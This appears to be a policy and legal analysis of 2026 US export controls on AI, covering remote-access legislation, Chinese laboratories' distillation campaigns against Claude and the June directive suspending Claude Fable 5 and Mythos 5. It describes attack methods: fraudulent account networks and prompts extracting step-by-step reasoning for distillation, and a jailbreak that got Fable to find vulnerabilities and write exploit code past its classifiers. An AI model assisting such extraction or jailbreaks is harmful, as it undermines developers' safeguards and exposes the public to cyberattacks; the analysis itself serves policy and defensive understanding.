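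Foreign employees' access to controlled data is easier to manage because the developer knows who its employees are. Universities, national laboratories and defence companies already use technology control plans, which set out who may see controlled information and how the organisation will protect it. For an AI developer, a plan could include logs of what staff ask internal models, personnel screening, restricted rooms and networks, training and regular audits. A foreign researcher could keep working on most projects while the developer limited her access to models or subjects likely to produce controlled data.

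A plan makes violations less likely and gives the developer records it can use to find and report them. It does not replace a licence where the law requires one, and staff can still get a controlled answer by accident.

Deemed-export rules can also hinder safety work. Many leading biosecurity experts are foreign nationals, according to an article in Lawfare. Sharing some biological information with them can be a deemed export even when they are in the United States, so a developer may need permission before these experts can help test whether its model is dangerous.

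### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving BIS clear authority over remote use. On January 12, 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. Republicans cast all 22 votes against it, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026).

The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), as printed in the Congressional Record, would amend ECRA so that BIS could regulate "remote access" as well as exports. It defines remote access as a foreign person's access, through the internet or another network, to an item under US jurisdiction that is physically somewhere else. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS could then require licences and punish violations. It would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned rules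 but would not need their approval.

House members talked mostly about chips. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, gave the example of a Chinese company renting a cluster of advanced chips in an overseas data centre. But the bill covers any "item", which under export law includes software and technology. If a model's weights are an item, BIS could probably require a licence for API access without having to show that access is a release.

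The bill is also broader than Baumgartner suggested. He told the House that it covered people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau. But the text refers to "a foreign person", so BIS could also use it to restrict customers in Britain or Japan. The bill would not make individual answers easier to classify.

The bill supports an argument that Commerce lacks authority over remote access under existing law. Its sponsor, Representative Mike Lawler, told the House that existing controls "do not apply to remote access of items", and Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS needed more authority. That is reasonable evidence but not conclusive, since Congress sometimes legislates to settle a doubt, and only one chamber has passed this bill. BIS issued its November 2026 rule on remote access to advanced chips without waiting for the bill.

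The Senate referred the House bill to its Banking Committee, which also has a companion bill introduced in December 2025. PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*, a legislative tracker, still listed the House bill in committee in August 2026. In June, two House members introduced a narrower Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to Commerce, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

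## Distillation and the federal response, 2026

A company that cannot obtain a frontier model's weights can collect the model's answers and train its own model on them. This practice, called distillation, became one of the US government's main complaints about Chinese AI companies during 2026. The White House condemned it in April, and three security agencies accused six companies by name in September, but the government did much less to punish anyone for it.

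### How distillation works

The company starts with a model it has already trained, which researchers call the student. It writes a large set of prompts, such as programming tasks or mathematics problems, sends them to a stronger model (the teacher) and stores the answers. It then trains the student to produce the same answers, one token at a time. For each token, the error is:

error = −ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's token)

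If the student gives the teacher's token a probability of 10 percent, the error is about 2.3. Training adjusts the student's weights to make that token more likely, and at 80 percent the error falls to about 0.22. After enough examples, the student tends to answer similar prompts the way the teacher would, including prompts not in the training set.

A developer distilling its own model can train the new model on the probabilities the original assigned to every possible token, which contain more information than the text alone. API customers usually receive only the text, so an outsider needs more answers to get the same benefit.

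A distiller can also use the teacher for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training favours the attempts that score well. The teacher can write the tasks or grade the student's attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes Chinese laboratories using its Claude models for both. It also describes prompts that asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that could have led to a finished answer. Such reasoning is especially useful for training because it shows the student how to reach an answer.

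Distillation does not reveal the teacher's weights, architecture or original training data. The student also learns only the abilities that the prompts elicit from the teacher, so a student trained on code the teacher wrote may remain poor at chemistry. The student still needs its own pre-training, and the company building it still needs chips to train and run it.

The teacher model's safeguards may not carry over to the student either. Distillers have little reason to collect refusals, so the student may see few examples of them. Distillers could train the student with their own safeguards, but Anthropic worries that many will not.

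Most distillation is uncontroversial. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. The dispute is about companies that use false accounts to distil a competitor's model without permission, a practice the US government calls "adversarial distillation".

### What the developers disclosed

In February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, according to The Next Web. Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

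| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities it targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and rewording politically sensitive questions to suit Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Multi-step tasks, coding, data analysis, operating a computer and interpreting images |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Multi-step coding tasks and use of software tools |

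These totals are large, but the number for a typical account is small:

16,000,000 exchanges ÷ 24,000 accounts ≈ 667 exchanges per account

A programmer who uses Claude all day could reach that number within a few weeks. Even if every account had done all its work in 30 days, the accounts would have averaged only about 22 exchanges a day each. Some were presumably much busier than others, but no account needed to stand out.

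The Chinese companies bought much of this access from proxy services, which resell American models through large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

Anthropic looked for patterns across accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. Some prompts looked innocent individually, but variations of them arrived tens of thousands of times. Anthropic linked the Moonshot accounts to the company because technical details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

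Anthropic later reported much larger campaigns. In June it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts to hold nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). That averages about 1,160 exchanges per account, still a modest number. In September Anthropic named seven China-based laboratories and attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba over a period beginning in May, according to WDEZ. The higher count may reflect more copying, better detection or both.

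Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, describes a July accusation that Moonshot had covertly used Claude Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only on June 9, so any copied answers probably went into the last stages of Kimi K3's training.

### How much distillation explains

The accused companies have mostly stayed silent. None of the three that Anthropic named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published its account. Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when the paper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and pointed out that the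 whole industry uses distillation.

China's Commerce Ministry said the US government's accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). The article also reports Anthropic's allegation that Chinese laboratories misused their own users' data by passing it to Claude as part of distillation.

Some of the criticism of Anthropic came from outside China. In February, Fortune (2026) covered a debate over where copying ends and normal industry practice begins. American developers trained their own models on large amounts of other people's writing, often without permission, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. This makes it harder for developers to argue that training on someone else's work is theft in itself, although it doesn't make fraudulent accounts lawful.

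In a joint advisory released in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) called distillation the "critical core" of Chinese companies' AI development, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They based this assessment mainly on the scale and sophistication of the distillation campaigns. The agencies also said the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

Companies would not run such large distillation campaigns if they got nothing from them, but the scale does not show how much worse their models would have been otherwise. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which strongly favours action against the companies, acknowledged in the spring that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any one laboratory.

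A rough calculation suggests that distillation could not replace ordinary training. If each of the 16 million answers in Anthropic's February disclosure had 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens, or about 0.1 percent of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 150 million tokens. These figures exclude answers that Anthropic did not detect and those from other developers' models. Carefully chosen answers can also be much more useful per token than ordinary web text, especially late in training.

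The advisory also contains errors, or at least loose wording. It lists a dozen American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed. Two of those models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after mid-2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, but OpenAI published that model's weights under a permissive licence, so using its answers would not require a false account.

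The agencies argue more convincingly that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of any data it got through distillation. DeepSeek had already said in its technical report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research.

### The White House memorandum of April 2026

On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent the heads of federal departments and agencies a memorandum known as NSTM-4. He wrote that foreign entities based mainly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". He said the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, along with jailbreaks that exposed proprietary information, according to Asia Times.

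Kratsios held that distillers cannot replicate the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). His concern, according to ASIS International, was that a copy could seem comparable on selected benchmarks and sell for far less. He also wrote that distillers could remove security protections and the mechanisms that keep models "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". That phrase reflects the administration's wider campaign against what it considers political bias in AI.

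The memorandum committed the administration to do four things:

- share information with US AI companies about distillation campaigns, including who is behind them and what tactics they use
- help companies coordinate their defences
- work with industry on best practices for detecting, limiting and remedying distillation
- "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

NSTM-4 did not penalise anyone or create a new legal duty for AI companies. It also recognised that distillation has legitimate uses, including developing open-weight models. A day after NSTM-4 was released, the State Department reportedly told US diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

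The agencies' September advisory carried out part of the plan by naming companies, describing their tactics and recommending defences. The fourth commitment was much vaguer. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, points out that Kratsios did not identify the powers the administration would use to hold distillers accountable or explain how it would enforce them. IAPS wanted the White House to do both publicly.

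Antitrust law complicates the second commitment. American developers already exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, but uncertainty about antitrust rules was limiting what they shared about distillation, according to an April Bloomberg report cited by Just Security. A developer that spots a network of false accounts would ideally warn its competitors immediately, but lawyers may want to review each disclosure first because competitors who share information can be accused of collusion.

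The Law Reform Institute has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for antitrust guidance on sharing information about distillation. The agencies issued similar guidance in 2014 to reassure companies that shared information about cyberattacks, and Congress passed an antitrust exemption for that sharing the following year. New guidance would not require legislation, though a later administration could withdraw it.

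### Legal tools against distillers

#### Contracts and criminal law

A developer's simplest remedy is to enforce its own terms of service. If it finds a false account, it can close it without going to court, but proxy networks can quickly open another. The developer could also sue for breach of contract, but it would have to identify the real customer behind the false name, prove its losses and then collect the money from a company in China.

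Criminal law may not cover distillation. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits people from accessing a computer without permission or going beyond the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer did not break this law when he searched a licence-plate database for money, because he had permission to use the database. By the same reasoning, a paying customer who only broke a rule against training on Claude's answers would probably not violate the Act.

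The case is stronger against someone who returns under a new name after a ban. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that a company had violated the Act by continuing to access Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop. Wire fraud might also apply, since the accounts relied on false identities. But prosecutors would need to explain what property the distillers had obtained by deception, because the distillers generally paid for their subscriptions.

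#### Trade secrets

Trade-secret law has a similar problem. A developer can hardly call an answer secret after sending it to a customer, and federal law expressly permits reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by studying it). Developers could reply that the law also lists "misrepresentation" as an improper way to obtain a secret, and that distillers lied about their identities and locations.

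Developers could also cite a 2020 Eleventh Circuit decision about insurance quotes. The court held that a company could have misappropriated a trade secret by using an automated program to collect millions of quotes from a competitor's database, even though anyone could look up a single quote for free. The comparison with distillation is imperfect, because those quotes came from an existing secret database, while a model writes its answers on request. Developers might have a better claim over reasoning that they hide from customers.

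The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 requires the president to sanction foreign parties that knowingly take part in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft seriously threatens national security, foreign policy or the economy. IAPS recommends considering sanctions on distillers under this law, but the president could use it much more confidently if Congress or a court first established that distillation can be trade-secret theft.

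#### The Entity List and sanctions

The government can add a company to the Entity List without proving theft. A committee of officials from several departments decides by majority vote whether there is reasonable cause to believe the company is acting against US national security or foreign policy interests.

Listing would not directly stop distillation, though. Anthropic already refuses to serve Chinese companies, and those companies get around the ban through proxies. It is also unclear whether API access counts as an export. Listing would mainly make it harder for a company to get chips, software and other American goods. It would also put pressure on US cloud providers and API resellers, which would have to check whether their customers were connected to the listed company.

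Sanctions under IEEPA could go much further by freezing a company's American assets and disrupting its payments, hosting and licensing agreements. American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models might then not know whether they could keep using the models or receive updates, and IEEPA's exemption for informational materials could lead to litigation. Just Security suggests that the government would need to issue general licences and give companies time to end existing business.

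Neither measure can easily contain capabilities that have already spread. Once a Chinese company has published a distilled model's weights, other companies can download the model or train on its answers without using an American service. Just Security cites research suggesting that capabilities from a few laboratories are already spreading through the Chinese AI industry in this way. Proxy operators may be more useful targets because several laboratories rely on them, but the operators could reopen under new names.

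### Why no company has been listed

An interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List in 2025, before the 2026 disclosures, according to a Reuters report summarised in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). As of June 17, 2026, the administration had not carried out the decision because it wanted to avoid friction with Beijing.

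The case against DeepSeek was broader than distillation. A senior State Department official had accused the company of supporting China's military and intelligence operations. If the administration was unwilling to list DeepSeek for that, it would probably be at least as reluctant to list it for violating an American company's terms of service.

Diplomacy was a plausible reason for the delay. When Kratsios issued his memorandum, Trump was three weeks away from a planned summit with President Xi Jinping in China. Just Security had argued that discretion over sanctions gives the president leverage, because he can offer to withhold them if the Chinese laboratories end their campaigns. But that leverage is weak if the other side doubts he would impose them. Anthropic's figures for Alibaba begin in April and continue after the memorandum, so the warning did not end that campaign.

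*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of October 2026, the government had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026), an opinion article in a student magazine, still called for such listings on November 15. Commerce's main action in November was its rule on remote computing, which limits Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres whether or not those companies have distilled an American model.

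### The proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on April 15, 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later by 43 votes to 0. The bill would give Commerce 180 days to determine which foreign companies had carried out "model extraction attacks" and which had provided networks of false accounts. Officials would also have to examine whether foreign governments had helped and study the attackers' methods. A report to Congress would follow 30 days later, with annual updates for three years.

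The bill would have the government publish a list of attackers. The existing interagency committee would then vote on whether to add them, and certain companies they own, to the Entity List. The bill would allow, but not require, the president to freeze their assets. It would also set up a voluntary, confidential channel for developers to report attacks, and direct the government to publish advice on preventing attacks.

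The president can already impose most of the bill's penalties. The bill would mainly add deadlines and public findings, which would make it harder for an administration to quietly shelve a case. But an administration that wanted to avoid a confrontation could still name a company and decline to sanction it.

*美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes critics' concerns about whom the bill might catch, because its definition relies too heavily on violations of terms of service. Companies write those terms and can change them at any time, so a developer could effectively decide what conduct exposes a foreign competitor to federal sanctions. The critics would limit the definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction of a model's abilities. They also want explicit protection for open-source development and safety research, and a public summary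 of the evidence in each case, because the government might otherwise rely on accusations from the developers.

Industry groups have different concerns, mainly about the cost for cloud providers of checking their customers.

IAPS supports the bill but thinks it should go further. It proposes several amendments:

- Officials should study the legal barriers that prevent developers from sharing information, including antitrust and privacy law, and recommend changes if necessary.
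- Commerce should be able to pass developers' confidential reports to other agencies, which may need them to prepare sanctions.
- Federal agencies should stop using AI models made by the listed companies, with exemptions for national security and research.
- The law should treat the listed companies as having taken part in significant trade-secret theft, which would help the president use the 2022 sanctions law.
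- Assessments should continue at least annually for five years.

The trade-secret amendment would have the largest legal effect because the government would no longer have to prove in each case that the answers contained a trade secret. That makes the critics' concerns about evidence more important, since a finding by Commerce could lead to mandatory sanctions under another law.

Distillers need computing power to train on the answers they collect, so IAPS also recommends that Commerce consider the risk of distillation when deciding on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and when assessing remote access to chips outside China. Anthropic, which has long supported export controls, similarly argues that much of Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends on American models, and that people are wrong to take this progress as evidence that the controls have failed.

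Just Security had suggested that Congress might attach Huizenga's bill to the annual defence authorization bill. In mid-November, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass Huizenga's bill. Like the other bills before this Congress, it will lapse in early January 2027 if it has not become law. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a milder proposal from October, under which NIST would develop guidance on countering distillation. The proposal would help developers defend themselves but would not punish distillers.

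### What developers can do themselves

Developers have acted against distillation without waiting for Congress. Anthropic has built software to recognise distillation prompts and coordinated accounts. The company shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities, and has tightened identity checks for educational, start-up and security-research accounts, which fraudsters had often exploited.

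The September advisory recommends looking for other signs, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and individual subscriptions that generate as much traffic as a large company.

The agencies also advise developers to subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful for training. Because the distiller still gets an answer, it may not realise that the developer has detected it. But the agencies found that Chinese companies use quality checks to detect such countermeasures and automatically switch to another route when a developer blocks them. Altered answers could also harm honest customers whom the developer wrongly suspects.

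In October 2026 Anthropic introduced a feature called "preserved thinking", which prevents users from editing earlier parts of a conversation. According to Zhou, this makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning in a structured form. Anthropic also strengthened the separation between its models.

These defences may be having some effect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story of November 26 carried by The Business Times, reports that the Chinese company Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had fallen behind schedule. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.ai had still hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but the person said the new limits on remote computing could push the release into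 early 2027 or later.

This is the most direct public evidence that countermeasures work. It also suggests that distillation mattered to Z.ai, since losing access to American models' answers would not have delayed the company if it had gained little from them. But the evidence comes from anonymous sources, and only one of them explained the delay. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, about four times as many as Z.ai's existing 750-billion-parameter model, and a project of that size could easily run late for other reasons.

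Z.ai also had an alternative in GLM-5.4, which it built on the existing model and released on November 23. The company says a new design allows GLM-5.4 to match models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion parameters.

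## The June 2026 directive on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government acted within a day against an American developer whose model it thought unsafe, though it had hesitated to penalise Chinese companies for copying American models. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone. Lutnick withdrew the requirement 18 days later, before any court had ruled on whether he had the power to impose it.

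### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. To stop people from using Fable 5 for hacking, Anthropic relied partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set these to block many harmless requests as well, so someone who got slightly past them would usually still be some way from anything harmful.

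Anthropic's relations with the government were already tense. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration had threatened export controls about two weeks earlier, when it learned that a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to a Mythos model. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the customer was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had revoked its access without any such threat.

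On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn that users could jailbreak the new models. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Amazon's complaint was surprising because the company is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

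Officials spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", without saying what the threat was. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable.

Lutnick required a licence for any export of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees and most foreign citizens living in the United States, but not permanent residents. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and explained how to apply for a licence, but not why the restriction was necessary.

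### The government's account and Anthropic's

Most public details of Friday's calls come from officials and people close to Anthropic who spoke anonymously to Axios and Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Their accounts conflict on almost every important point.

| Point in dispute | Officials' version | Version from Anthropic's side |
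|---|---|---|
| Before the release | They had told Anthropic that Fable would be the first test of Order 14409 | Anthropic had notified the government several times and received explicit approval |
| The request to act | Anthropic brushed off the problem, and hours of calls failed to change its mind | Officials gave no details and a 90-minute deadline, and Anthropic never refused to fix anything |
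| Reaching chief executive Dario Amodei | Anthropic said he was at a wellness retreat and unavailable | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes |
| The jailbreak | It opened the full hacking abilities of Mythos | It exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find |

David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar and co-chair of a presidential advisory council on science and technology, gave the government's version in a post on X the next day. He wrote that officials had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of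 the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Another official complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" Order 14409, although the order's testing arrangements are voluntary.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It also says that Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to set up a fair and transparent process for doing so. It warned that recalling models over narrow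 jailbreaks would stop every developer from releasing new ones, because nobody knows how to prevent all such jailbreaks.

### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. At least eight models could produce the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. If these results are right, an attacker without access to Fable could still use other models to do everything the report had demonstrated.

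Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request, called the government's response "way out of line" with what the report contained. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Amazon's main worry was that Fable would write "proofs of concept", short programs that demonstrate a flaw. Security teams use these to understand and fix vulnerabilities, but an attacker can develop one into a working attack.

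This evidence favours Anthropic, but much of it comes from the company itself. It also doesn't settle whether the same technique could have unlocked more of the model's abilities against a harder target. Officials said it could. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks described the jailbreak as giving access to a working cyber weapon. Officials offered no public test results in June to support these claims.

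Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not "on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026). When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler replied that CAISI, Commerce's testing centre, handles such assessments. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the original safeguards and the later ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That finding is hard to reconcile with a grave weakness in the original version.

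One official gave Axios a different reason for treating Anthropic's models as a special case. The official said that no other model was as capable as Mythos, and that the administration wanted a say over any model that capable until the government had strengthened its own defences. On this view, any weakness in Fable's safeguards was worrying because the model behind them was so capable, even if the first examples were trivial. That would explain why tests on weaker models did not change officials' minds, and it would mean that fixing one jailbreak could not fully resolve their concern.

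### How the controls ended

The two sides then talked every day. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15, and Anthropic began building new safeguards with the government's help.

On June 26 Lutnick partly lifted the controls on Mythos 5, writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use it (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations on a list attached to his letter, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees (terms quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Anthropic described the first group to regain access as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter left the controls on Fable 5 in place.

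Lutnick withdrew the rest on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. In his announcement, quoted by Fox Business, he cited BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models but did not say what had reduced them.

The main technical change was a new classifier for Fable. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, and Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead. A determined attacker can keep trying, however. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be:

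1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 percent

Anthropic says that the occasional answer that gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker, and it monitors accounts for misuse. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about significant jailbreaks, and computing power for official tests. It began drafting a common scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The draft has four criteria: how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it.

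Such a scale would not have ended the argument over Amazon's jailbreak, because officials and developers could still disagree about which score should count for more. By Anthropic's description, the jailbreak added almost nothing to what other models could do, so it would score low on the first criterion. But asking a model to read some code and fix the flaws takes little skill, so the jailbreak might score high for ease of use.

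### The concern about retaliation

Many observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic for an earlier dispute. In February 2026 the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk after Amodei refused to allow unrestricted military use of Claude, citing concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. Anthropic sued, and on August 27 federal district judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

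A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions could make it unreliable in military operations. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

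The administration denied that the June directive was connected to the Pentagon's earlier dispute with Anthropic. Sacks wrote that the dispute was not the reason for the directive, and a White House official called it "completely unrelated" and said that officials had never wanted to restrict the models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth weakened that denial by celebrating the directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. The blogger Reece (2026) also suspected that mutual mistrust had played a part.

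Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) pointed out the odd result that the Pentagon considered Anthropic too dangerous for the government's own use while Commerce considered its models too dangerous for foreigners. Some officials seemed at least as annoyed by Anthropic's manner as by the jailbreak. One source familiar with their thinking told Axios that the solution might simply be an "attitude fix" if Anthropic could not make its models impossible to jailbreak.

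Other evidence suggests that the security concern was genuine. Amazon, which raised it, had a large financial interest in Anthropic's success. The government had not objected to Fable's release three days earlier, and it lifted the controls fairly quickly once Anthropic made changes. Mayer Brown notes that a second developer limited a new model's launch to trusted partners on June 26 at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure for long. Distrust probably made officials act faster and more broadly than they otherwise would have, but no public evidence shows that they invented the security concern.

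### The two legal authorities

Lutnick cited section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 export control law's provision on emerging and foundational technologies. It lets Commerce impose interim controls on these technologies, and gives the example of informing a person that an export needs a licence. Congress therefore expected Commerce to use letters like this one in some cases.

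However, the section covers technologies that agencies have already identified as essential to national security. Agencies are supposed to identify these technologies through a process that involves several departments and public comment, but nothing public shows that they had done so for Anthropic's models. Two House Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether Commerce had followed the process and, if not, what allowed the department to skip it. They also asked whether Commerce had tested every developer's models against the same standard.

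Commerce could reply that an interim control would be useless if officials had to wait months for comments before imposing it. That reading of "interim" is sensible, but it would let officials bypass the identification process whenever they were in a hurry. Kessler told the House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review, and that BIS needs the State, Defense and Energy departments to sign off on licences but not on is-informed letters. In that answer he explained how BIS issues a letter, but not when the agencies had identified Anthropic's models as a technology that BIS could control.

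Lutnick also cited section 744.22(b) of the EAR. It lets BIS require a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, will use the item or obtain it indirectly. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for finding such a risk, but the firm found no precedent for using the rule to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. Harvard Law Review notes that Lutnick did not say which military intelligence uses he had in mind.

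#### Whether a rule about named countries can support a worldwide ban

The government's best argument concerns diversion, in which a permitted buyer passes an item to a forbidden one. Anthropic already refused service in China, so a Chinese intelligence officer would probably use a front company or reseller in a third country, as Chinese AI companies had done to distil Claude. A licence requirement for China alone would therefore have added very little. The telecom company's access to Mythos also suggested that Anthropic could not always identify a risky customer by its location.

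Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the case for acting broadly at first, by stopping a suspected export immediately and settling the technical facts afterwards. If officials honestly believed that a jailbreak had given hundreds of millions of people access to a powerful cyber weapon, a few days of excessive caution might seem reasonable.

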